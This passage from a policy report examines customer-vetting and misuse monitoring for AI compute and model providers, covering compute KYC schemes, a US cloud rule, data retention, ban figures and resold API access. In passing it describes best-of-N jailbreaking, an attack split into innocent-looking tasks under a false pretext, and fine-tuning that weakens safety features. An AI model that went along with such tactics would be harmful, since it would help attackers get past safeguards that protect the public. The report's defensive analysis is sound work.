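Some providers already had simple limits. Microsoft restricted how quickly customers could send requests to its face service. Amazon detected at most 100 faces in one image, though a customer could get around this by cutting a photograph of a crowd into pieces. Javadi and colleagues were unsure whether Amazon's limit was meant to prevent surveillance.

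Their other method was for the provider to build a profile of normal use and look for customers who departed from their own past behaviour or from what other customers did. The provider would not need to know the danger in advance. If a company that had only ever translated text suddenly began detecting thousands of faces, the provider would investigate. Acquirers monitor merchants' sales in a similar way. The method might also expose customers trying to reverse-engineer a model. Such customers may spread their requests over many accounts, so the provider would have to look for patterns across accounts as well as within them.

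Javadi and colleagues proposed these ideas without testing them, so their paper is not evidence that monitoring works. They left open how accurate the warning signs would be and how much computing power the monitoring would need.

They also found that if EU or national law required the monitoring, a provider might not need explicit consent from the people whose data appears in customers' requests, because EU rules allow the use of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards. A provider in Europe may need legislation to build a system like the one Visa and Mastercard could build through private contracts.

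### Know your customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their customers are, and fuller versions also cover what the customer does and who owns it. In 2023 Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* brought the phrase into AI policy. It proposed that developers of powerful models should know the cloud their models run on, that companies should know the customers who use the models for sensitive purposes, and that the public should be able to tell which content came from AI. Microsoft sells cloud computing as well as AI, so it would have to make many of these checks itself, but it could afford them more easily than a small competitor could.

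Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a detailed scheme for companies that rent out computing power to check their customers, partly to close a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips through a cloud service, and US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting them. Egan and Heim preferred checks to a complete ban because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

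Their scheme would apply only to customers who used a very large amount of computing power, which they measured as the total number of calculations:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second on each chip × seconds of use

If a customer runs 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A cloud company already bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate this figure without reading the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which few models had reached at the time. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, partly because better training methods achieve the same result with fewer operations.

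The cloud company would receive warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached it without passing the checks would lose access. For each customer above the threshold, the company would have to:

- Verify the customer's registration, directors and owners, including the owners' home addresses and dates of birth.
- Ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer would rent it out to others.
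- Watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as training a new model when the customer had said it would only run a finished one.
- Report high-risk customers to the government, such as those on a US trade blacklist, those with unclear funding, and those asking for far more computing power than the leading models needed.
- Keep records of customers it refused as well as those it accepted.

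The government could order the company to suspend or end service to a customer that broke the rules, and could fine companies that deliberately ignored their duties.

Egan and Heim took a warning from the history of banking. Starting in 1972, US banks had to report large cash transactions, but regulators did not enforce the rule and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but it also led more customers to evade reporting by splitting large sums into amounts below the $10,000 threshold.

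An AI developer could do something similar by renting 30% of the threshold amount from each of four cloud companies. The total would be 120% of the threshold, but no company would see enough to trigger even the first warning. Egan and Heim therefore wanted cloud companies to share information, although competition law might restrict this. Splitting the training would probably be harder than splitting cash deposits, because large models train best on chips with fast connections between them.

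The other main weakness was that the cloud company might be unable to verify what a customer was doing. Training a model and running a finished one both use a lot of computing power, and some cloud services are designed so that the company itself can't see the customer's data. Egan and Heim thought the company could often infer the purpose from the number of chips and how they were connected, but called for more research.

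They expected the scheme to be cheap because it would affect so few customers. That is plausible at a threshold as high as GPT-4's, but banking shows how costs can grow when the rules cover everyone. They cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

Egan and Heim based their scheme on the laws against money laundering, not on card network rules, and this affects who would pay for harm. A cloud company could owe a penalty for failing to check a customer or report it. But if the company met every requirement and the customer still caused a disaster, the scheme would not require it to compensate the victims, whereas an acquirer must cover chargebacks even when it is not at fault.

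### The Commerce Department's cloud rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which proposed checks on a much larger group of customers. The proposal rested on two presidential orders that relied on emergency economic powers. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers. They could abandon one server and quickly rent another, or buy access from foreign resellers that kept no record of who they were. Joe Biden signed the second in October 2023 and added reports on the training of large AI models.

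The rule would apply to "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing power on which customers run software of their choice), including free trials. A cloud company would have to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses. It would then have to verify the identities of only its foreign customers. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

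A foreign hacker could avoid a check that applied only to foreigners by pretending to be American. The department asked for comments on whether the information it proposed to collect would be enough to tell foreigners from Americans.

If the customer was a company, the cloud provider would also have to identify its "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who owned or controlled at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. A company with four equal owners would have to name all four. With five equal owners, each would hold 20%, too little to meet the ownership test, so the provider would have to work out who had substantial control. The department asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

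Each provider could choose its own methods as long as they let it form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would need a procedure for customers it could not verify, which might include refusing the account or monitoring it more closely. It would also have to help honest customers who failed the checks and people whose details a criminal had used to open an account. Merchants get less help than this when they try to get off Mastercard's list of dropped merchants, though the proposal let each provider decide how appeals would work.

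American resellers would have the same duties as the cloud companies. A cloud company would have to make sure that its foreign resellers checked their own customers. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* explains that the company would have to take steps to close the account of a foreign reseller that had no identification programme or made no good-faith effort to prevent abuse. Acquirers have a similar duty to supervise payment facilitators. The record-keeping would also be similar. A cloud company would keep its records for at least two years after an account was closed or last used.

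The AI part of the rule would require a cloud company to file a report whenever it knew that a foreign customer could use its service to train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would send its reports to the cloud company, which would pass them to the department. The department would set the technical definition of such a model, perhaps as an amount of computing power, and update it over time.

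The definition of "knowledge" included deliberately ignoring or avoiding the facts. This would have partly solved the problem Javadi and colleagues described, in which a provider protects itself by not looking at what its customers do. It would have been less effective against a provider that never collects that information, because such a provider has few facts to ignore.

The proposal also let the Secretary of Commerce, after an investigation, order every US cloud company to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country where many hackers rented American servers. Mastercard can similarly exclude a merchant from all its acquirers, but model providers have no such power. Restricting an entire country would be very crude, however, because most of the people affected would have done nothing wrong.

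### Objections to the rule

The department had asked for views on the 2021 order before it wrote the rule, and 21 people or organisations replied. Many supported keeping records on customers. Some said capable hackers would evade identity checks. Others worried about the cost, about European privacy law, or about foreign customers moving to cloud companies outside the United States.

The department replied that it had allowed providers to adapt their checks to the risk. It would also exempt a provider from the identity checks, though not from the rest of the rule, if the provider had a strong enough abuse-prevention programme. On privacy, it said that the information was either unprotected by law or covered by an exception. These replies address the cost reasonably well, but making identity checks flexible doesn't make them harder to evade.

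The complaints continued after the department published the full proposal. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, said the rule would harm a wide range of businesses, internet users' privacy and ultimately national security. The technology think tank ITIF agreed in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign hackers should not be able to exploit American cloud services, but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

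The privacy objection has some merit because the rule would make providers collect information from every customer to find a small number of hackers. The evasion argument is weaker than it seems, because a false identity costs money and leaves records, and the rule was partly meant to give investigators a trail to follow after an attack. The history of transaction laundering suggests that determined criminals would pay for false identities, while less organised ones might not.

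### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) does not mention the rule, though it covers only selected bureau actions up to June 2026. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks, which rested on the order Trump had signed himself.

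In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took another approach to part of the same problem by announcing controls on the use of advanced chips through data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

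A data centre therefore needs to know who ultimately owns its large customers, which was one of the aims of the 2024 proposal. But the new rule is an export control, and its licence requirement depends on where a customer or its parent is based, not on whether the customer has a record of fraud or hacking.

### Why these checks would miss most misuse of finished models

Suppose a fraudster uses an ordinary API account to write 100,000 phishing emails. If each email contains 500 word fragments and the model performs a trillion operations per fragment, the job takes 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/400,000 of the 2 × 10²⁵ used in the training run described above. Any threshold high enough to single out the developers of leading models would miss the fraudster.

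Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the fraudster isn't the cloud company's customer. The model provider rents chips from the cloud company, and the fraudster buys answers from the provider or from an app built on its model. A cloud company could vet the model provider thoroughly without learning that the fraudster existed. The equivalent in card payments would be verifying the acquirer's identity but not the shop's.

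Egan and Heim said their scheme covered only the development of AI systems. They left the running of finished models for later work, and noted that some less advanced models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

The Commerce Department's identity checks would have covered somewhat more, because they applied regardless of how much computing power a customer rented. They would have covered, for example, a foreign criminal who rented a server to run a downloaded model. But the rule defined infrastructure to include only services that let customers run software of their own choice. Ordinary API customers only send questions to a provider's model, so the rule probably would not have covered them. Model providers separately began checking some of those customers' identities.

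### Vetting companies that modify a model

In 2025, Williams and colleagues studied a group closer to API customers. These "downstream developers" take another company's model and change it, for example by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. This often costs less than 1% of the original training, so a rule based on training cost could miss it. There are also many such developers. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

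Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to follow harmful instructions, and OpenAI's checks on the training data did not detect it. Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken a model's safety features. Vetting might stop a developer with a bad record from training a model to follow harmful instructions, but it would not stop an honest developer from weakening the safety features by accident. Williams and colleagues called confirmed examples of actual harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is difficult to prove that a particular modification caused the harm.

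They listed vetting as one of seven duties a law could place on model providers, along with monitoring and limits on modification. A provider might have to check a developer before allowing it to fine-tune a model beyond a certain amount, and refuse if the developer had broken the rules before. They also noted that a contract could make the developer responsible for any fines the provider had to pay because of the developer. As with card network fines passed down to merchants, the provider would bear the loss if the developer had disappeared or had no money.

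Williams and colleagues recommended that governments begin with voluntary guidance and duties on the providers of powerful models, then watch for harm, rather than subject all downstream developers to new rules. If these steps proved insufficient, a small group of downstream developers might have to register with a regulator and show that their changes had not made a model unacceptably dangerous. Williams and colleagues recognised that providers facing such duties might forbid useful modifications, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove compliance. Acquirers' treatment of lawful but risky merchants suggests that the first worry is realistic.

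Williams and colleagues pointed out that a rule against serving developers with a bad record would also need a shared register of those developers. Mastercard already has such a list for merchants, and a merchant that wants to be removed must ask the acquirer that added it. This would work poorly for AI, because a provider may compete with its own customers. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers to use its models' answers to train substitutes for its own products. If OpenAI could add a start-up to the register for breaking that ban and then decide the appeal, the start-up could lose access to every other provider's models because of a dispute with a competitor.

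## What model providers can see and whom they cut off, 2024 to 2026

After OpenAI stopped reviewing applications in 2022, it relied on monitoring to find misuse. By 2026 Anthropic was closing millions of accounts in six months. But some of the largest business customers had contracts that barred the provider from storing their requests. Software that searches for rare, serious misuse also tends to flag many more innocent accounts than harmful ones.

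### What reaches the provider

If a tutoring company with 20,000 students builds an app on OpenAI's API, OpenAI has the company's account and payment details, the students' questions and the model's answers. OpenAI's abuse logs can also hold the results of its classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether text is harmful.

OpenAI can tell one student from another only if the company sends the optional safety identifier, which it can do even if it buys access through another firm. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how gateway customers can attach an identifier that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta will receive.

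The identifier is useful only if the company assigns it honestly. OpenAI asks companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, but it sees only scrambled codes, so it can't easily check whether they do. A dishonest company could give a blocked user a new code, or invent 1,000 students and divide its own requests among them. Mastercard's ID for a shop behind a payment facilitator is harder to fake, because the facilitator must hand over its vetting records on request.

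OpenAI also says it cannot currently unblock an identifier. If it blocks an honest student by mistake, the simplest remedy is for the company to issue the student a new identifier, which OpenAI doesn't want companies to do for real offenders.

### What contracts and privacy law hide

Under zero data retention, the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing a request. OpenAI approves customers for this individually, and they become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. Even for these customers, OpenAI scans every uploaded image for child sexual abuse and keeps any it flags for a person to review, because US law requires it to report such material.

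The provider can still run classifiers on each incoming request and block suspicious ones. But it can't go back to earlier requests when a pattern emerges, and no employee can check whether a classifier was right. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, warns customers that detection may be less accurate without human review.

Model providers may be unable to see the same material when customers use their models through a cloud platform. Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock both keep the retained content from Anthropic's most capable models on their own systems.

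Privacy law also limits what providers can do. According to Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, a business customer is the "controller" of any personal data in its requests and Anthropic is only the "processor". In European law, a controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor generally acts on the controller's instructions. Anthropic's freedom to investigate an app's end users therefore depends partly on its contract with the app's owner. Storing a customer's data in a particular country can also reduce what the provider can see. OpenAI, for example, will store a customer's data in Canada or Japan only if it has approved that customer for zero retention or a similar option that keeps content out of the abuse logs.

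### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Some misuse becomes visible only when somebody compares many requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of questions that each look like ordinary research but together reveal an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 500 of them would give the attacker a 92% chance of at least one success:

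1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

A system that discards each request can't compare it with the 499 others.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The operators deliberately divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent, and told the model they worked for a security firm that was testing defences.

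The 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced in June 2026 for its most capable models makes such comparisons possible. Javadi and colleagues had predicted in 2020 that customers with commercially sensitive work might refuse monitoring, and Anthropic also expected customers to object. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic called the change "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

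OpenAI took the opposite position in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that compares related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Anthropic soon announced its own version, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. More than 100 customers helped design it, and Anthropic also consulted leaders at Mastercard and Visa.

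| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | What the provider's staff can learn about suspected misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI's logs, normally for up to 30 days | The content |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere, except images flagged as possible child abuse | That a request set off a classifier |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The type of misuse and its severity |
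| Anthropic, most capable models bought directly | Anthropic's systems, for at least 30 days | The content, if software flags it and an approved reviewer opens it |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Cloud storage the customer can control | Little or nothing, because the customer's own staff review the flags |

Anthropic's new system suits a bank whose employee misuses the model or whose password a criminal has stolen, because the bank wants to know and its staff can investigate. But if the customer itself is dishonest, the warning would go to the wrongdoer. This is probably a small risk for now, since most of the companies that helped design the system are large and well known. Until the system is available, Anthropic lets some customers use its newest models with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this mainly to customers' own internal applications, which avoids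 most of the problem of unknown end users.

OpenAI's system leaves more power with the provider, because OpenAI can cut off a customer based on an alert. But its staff can't read the requests to check whether the alert was right. A customer who wants to appeal may have to hand over the material that zero retention was meant to keep private.

OpenAI can also cancel zero retention for a particular customer and model if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a wrongdoer time to leave.

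Anthropic relaxed its rule within about three months. It says the rule caused problems for regulated companies, but competition probably mattered too, because a bank that disliked the rule could use OpenAI instead.

### From a flag to a closed account

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it began using classifiers to sort requests by risk, and it currently pays particular attention to biology and chemistry. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the customer's whole company loses access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back an answer to a single user while it runs extra checks.

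The provider then must work out whether several accounts belong to the same person or group. Shared payment cards, internet addresses and devices are the obvious clues. PayPal ran similar searches after researchers reported booters' accounts. Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, which was one of its reasons for keeping data. Resold accounts make this harder because many unrelated buyers can send requests through the same account.

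Next, a person may look at the flagged material. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers open retained business conversations, and it records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Who loses access depends partly on whether a company sends safety identifiers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models especially good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. For these models, OpenAI may suspend an entire company that sends no identifiers. If the company sends them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The tutoring company therefore has a strong reason to send identifiers, since without them, one student's misuse could end service for all 20,000.

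OpenAI says these checks may flag legitimate security research because it is still adjusting them. A customer who needs access before the seven-day suspension ends can contact support. Anthropic's listed reasons for bans include repeated policy violations, breaches of its terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported countries. People whose accounts it has closed can appeal using a form.

Model providers don't fine customers for misuse. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that AI companies had suspended accounts but had never sued for damages or an injunction. They doubted that a court would enforce many of the terms, partly because AI companies probably don't own copyright in what their models produce. They also noted that a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it can't control what other people do with a model's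 answers. A counterfeit shop that lost its merchant account often also lost months of withheld revenue, whereas a banned API customer mainly loses access.

In a few cases, the last step is a report to the authorities. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against the digital fingerprints of known images, which leaves little room for judgement. Only 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or imminent danger to a child, where somebody has to interpret what a person meant.

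### The cases that providers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports that describe people they have caught. In 2025 Anthropic described an operation that sold political influence campaigns to clients in several countries. The operation used Claude to write posts and to decide when each of more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

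In August 2025 Anthropic reported a more damaging case, in which a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to look for similar activity and gave technical details to the authorities. Access to the criminal's requests helped Anthropic reconstruct the crime in detail but had not prevented the thefts.

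A provider may know even less about what happens after the model answers. OpenAI banned a user who had asked ChatGPT to help with a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records. The tool would give early warning when people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk were about to travel. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build the software, and OpenAI could not confirm whether any Chinese government body had used such a tool.

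These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, but the companies choose which cases to publish, and they can choose only from those they caught. If a company described 20 operations one year and 40 the next, misuse might have doubled, or the company might have hired more investigators. The cases also can't show what share of misuse the companies miss, how many innocent customers they investigated, or whether a banned group moved to another provider. The people caught misusing ChatGPT or Claude Code were the provider's direct users, so their cases provide little evidence of how well it can find someone who misuses its model through another company's app.

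### What Anthropic's ban figures show

Anthropic also publishes total numbers of bans and appeals, starting with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025):

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
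| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no explanation. It may have had many more users, faced a wave of accounts opened in bulk, or switched on a detection system that made more mistakes. Either more mistaken bans or more lenient reviewers could explain why a larger share of appeals succeeded.

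Anthropic's totals for different periods may not be fully comparable. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) referred only to violations of the company's usage policy. By January 2026 Anthropic was also including breaches of its other terms and sign-ups from unsupported countries, so the same total covers both extortion and signing up from the wrong country. The totals also don't separate chat users from API customers, so they don't show how many businesses lost access.

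As with Mastercard's list of dropped merchants, the success rate of appeals isn't the overall error rate. If the only mistakes in early 2026 were the bans Anthropic reversed, it wrongly closed 42,000 accounts. If mistakes were as common among all banned accounts as among those that appealed, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, for the same reasons as with merchants. Anthropic could narrow the range by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and publishing the result. Even so, outsiders can learn more about mistakes from these figures than from anything Visa or Mastercard publishes about merchants.

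### Why most flags can be wrong

Very rare misuse is harder for a provider to find than fake accounts. A provider might have 1 million accounts, 100 of them seriously harmful. Its detection system might catch 95% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the others.

The system flags 95 harmful accounts and 0.1% of the 999,900 innocent ones, or about 1,000. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,095 flagged accounts are harmful. If the provider banned them all, it would cut off more than ten innocent customers for each harmful one.

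The system makes many mistakes despite its tiny error rate because innocent accounts outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to 1. If 10,000 of the million accounts were harmful, as might be true of spam, the same system would flag 9,500 of them and 990 innocent accounts, so about 91% of its flags would be right. A provider may therefore be able to ban spammers automatically with fairly few errors but unable to do the same for people planning a cyberattack.

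A second review helps a great deal. Suppose human reviewers confirm 90% of the harmful accounts that the system flagged and clear 95% of the innocent ones:

| Stage | Harmful accounts | Innocent accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the automated system | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| After human review | about 86 | about 50 | 63% |

The provider now bans about 50 innocent customers instead of 1,000, but it misses about 14 harmful accounts instead of 5. If each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 365 hours and cost $21,900 at $60 an hour, or roughly $250 for each harmful account confirmed. That is little compared with the cost of a serious attack. However, the provider has to repeat the reviews every time it checks its accounts, and innocent customers may be unable to use the service while they wait.

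The improvement also depends on the reviewers having evidence that the classifier didn't. If they see only the messages that misled it, they may make the same mistake. They do better if they can read earlier requests, find out what the customer sells or ask the customer for an explanation. A security firm could produce its contract with the owner of the network it is testing. Under zero retention the reviewers can't read earlier requests, so the customer's answer may be the only new evidence.

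More accurate software would be another solution, but for half of its flags to be right without human review, it could wrongly flag only about 95 of the 999,900 innocent accounts, or fewer than one in 10,000.

### When should a provider tell the police?

Wrongly reporting a user to the police, or failing to report a real threat, can do more harm than the loss of an account. In February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. She had used ChatGPT directly and was not an API customer.

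OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system flagged the shooter's account, and staff reviewed it. They closed the account because she had broken the usage policy, but they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's test for contacting the police. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account, which its system for finding repeat offenders had missed.

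The classifier worked, and a person reviewed its flag. If OpenAI's description of events is complete, the company erred in deciding whom to tell and failed to keep a banned user out. The ban also left OpenAI unable to see what she did unless it found her new account.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a person may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. OpenAI had started changing the criteria some months before the letter, but O'Leary did not mention a review of accounts it had already banned. Without one, OpenAI would miss any previously banned users who met only the new criteria.

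Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that OpenAI staff recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. Survivors allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). These are claims in lawsuits that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss. Better evidence may follow, because a US judge has ordered OpenAI to release the shooter's ChatGPT records with most of the redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

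Even if OpenAI made the wrong decision about this account, a much lower threshold for everyone would lead to many false reports to the police. O'Leary says that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. Suppose 30 people among 300 million users were planning a mass killing, and the error rates were the same as in the example above. The software and the reviewers together would identify about 26 of the 30, but they would also report about 15,000 people who were planning nothing, so fewer than one report in 500 would be correct.

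Real reviewers may do better than this, since some people state their plans openly. A report can also help someone who is in crisis but would never have attacked anyone. The police response matters too, since a phone call to a family harms an innocent person far less than an armed raid. But police who receive 15,000 reports may give each one less attention, including the 26 that matter.

Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) quotes a safety advocate, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who said the bill's effect would depend on the details. Two important details are whether a company that reports in good faith is protected if it is wrong, and whether it can be punished for staying silent. A company that faces a penalty only for silence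 has reason to report too much, much as an unsure acquirer has reason to add a merchant to Mastercard's list.

Such a report would be even harder to make about someone using an app built on the API. If the shooter had used such an app, OpenAI might have had only a scrambled identifier for her and the name of the company that sent it. OpenAI could have blocked the identifier within minutes, but the police would have needed the company to tell them who she was.

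## Resold access to AI models, 2025 to 2026

A relay resells access to AI models by forwarding its buyers' requests through accounts held in other names, so OpenAI or Anthropic sees an approved customer and not the people who wrote the requests. This practice is the closest thing in AI to transaction laundering, in which a hidden business takes card payments through an approved merchant's account. A company that builds an app on a provider's model usually knows its users and can name one if the police ask, but a relay often can't or won't. Most of the public evidence about relays dates from 2026 and concerns buyers in China, where neither company sells access.

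### Who supplies, runs and uses a relay

Matt Lenhard, a software engineer, came across relays while working on an AI gateway that fraudsters kept abusing. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, draws on a Chinese-language forum and on prices from 49 relays, and describes four layers:

- Merchants sell ready-made accounts and virtual payment cards.
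- Account pools combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts and offer them through a single connection.
- Relays put a shop front on a pool, with billing, customer support and competitive prices.
- Buyers include individual developers, start-ups and mid-sized software firms, along with some larger companies.

One operator often runs both the pool and the relay. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article summarising research by the think tank ChinaTalk, also lists identity brokers and people who supply their biometric data as suppliers. Mastercard forbids payment facilitators from forming chains like this.

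Most of the relays Lenhard examined ran on one of two free programs, one-api and new-api. Both are legitimate, and many companies use them to share their own accounts among staff. A government ban on the software would hurt those companies, so any action has to target how a relay gets its accounts or what it does with them.

Many buyers live in countries where the model providers don't offer access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 resale services in the code behind 187 academic papers, most of them by authors in places such as China. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Zilan Qian's research for ChinaTalk, which Commsrisk quotes, also found that the range of buyers extends far beyond AI laboratories.

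Others want a lower price. The ten cheapest relays on Lenhard's list had median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. Lenhard describes this as 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent, but the buyer pays 0.13 yuan, or about two US cents, for each dollar of usage. A reseller that paid the official price could not charge 2% of it for long, so the relay is probably using free credits, shared subscriptions or stolen accounts, or delivering a cheaper model than it advertises.

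Some buyers of resold access need to hide. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of dating apps whose operators used Chinese resellers to obtain and rotate their access to Claude. Claude posed as real people on the apps and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

### Gateways, resellers, fake accounts and stolen keys

Discussions of relays often mix up four arrangements that harm different people:

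| Arrangement | Whose account carries the request | What is wrong with it | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful gateway | The gateway's or the customer's own | Nothing, if the provider allows it | Nobody needs to, since the provider knows the gateway |
| Resale against the provider's terms | The reseller's own, which it pays for | It breaks a contract | The provider, if the use looks too heavy or varied for one customer |
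| Account opened by fraud | An invented person's or company's | It deceives the provider and may be a crime | The provider, or a cardholder whose card paid for it |
| Stolen key or login | A real customer's | It is theft from that customer | The customer, when the bill arrives |

Zhang and colleagues distinguished lawful gateways from what they call "shadow APIs" by whether the service publicly documents where it sends requests and whose credentials it uses. They classed OpenRouter, which discloses its routing, as lawful. A single relay can fit several of the other rows because its pool may contain accounts of every kind.

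Whether resale is illegal depends on how the reseller got access. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes the ban on Chinese users to the US government. But *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that the Commerce Department did not treat API access to a model as covered by export controls. A reseller that paid for its own accounts and sold access to a student in Shanghai would mainly have broken the provider's terms. According to CNAS, using fraudulent credentials is probably a crime in the United States.

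Fraudulent accounts often rely on promotional credits. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a service called Poison Claude that hoarded $100 bonus credits from Amazon Web Services and had nearly 900 active users. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against such fraud. Okta also saw more than 105,000 fraudulent sign-up attempts at one AI video company in a month, all from just 251 internet addresses.

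Thieves obtain keys by infecting computers with software that copies saved logins. Kirk's team examined one batch of stolen data from 5,871 infected machines and found thousands of valid login tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys. One software architect received a $25,000 bill for usage he had not authorised, and an organisation incurred nearly $1 million in charges before it stopped the fraud. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) also reports fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. These individual cases can't show how much of the relay market relies on stolen keys.

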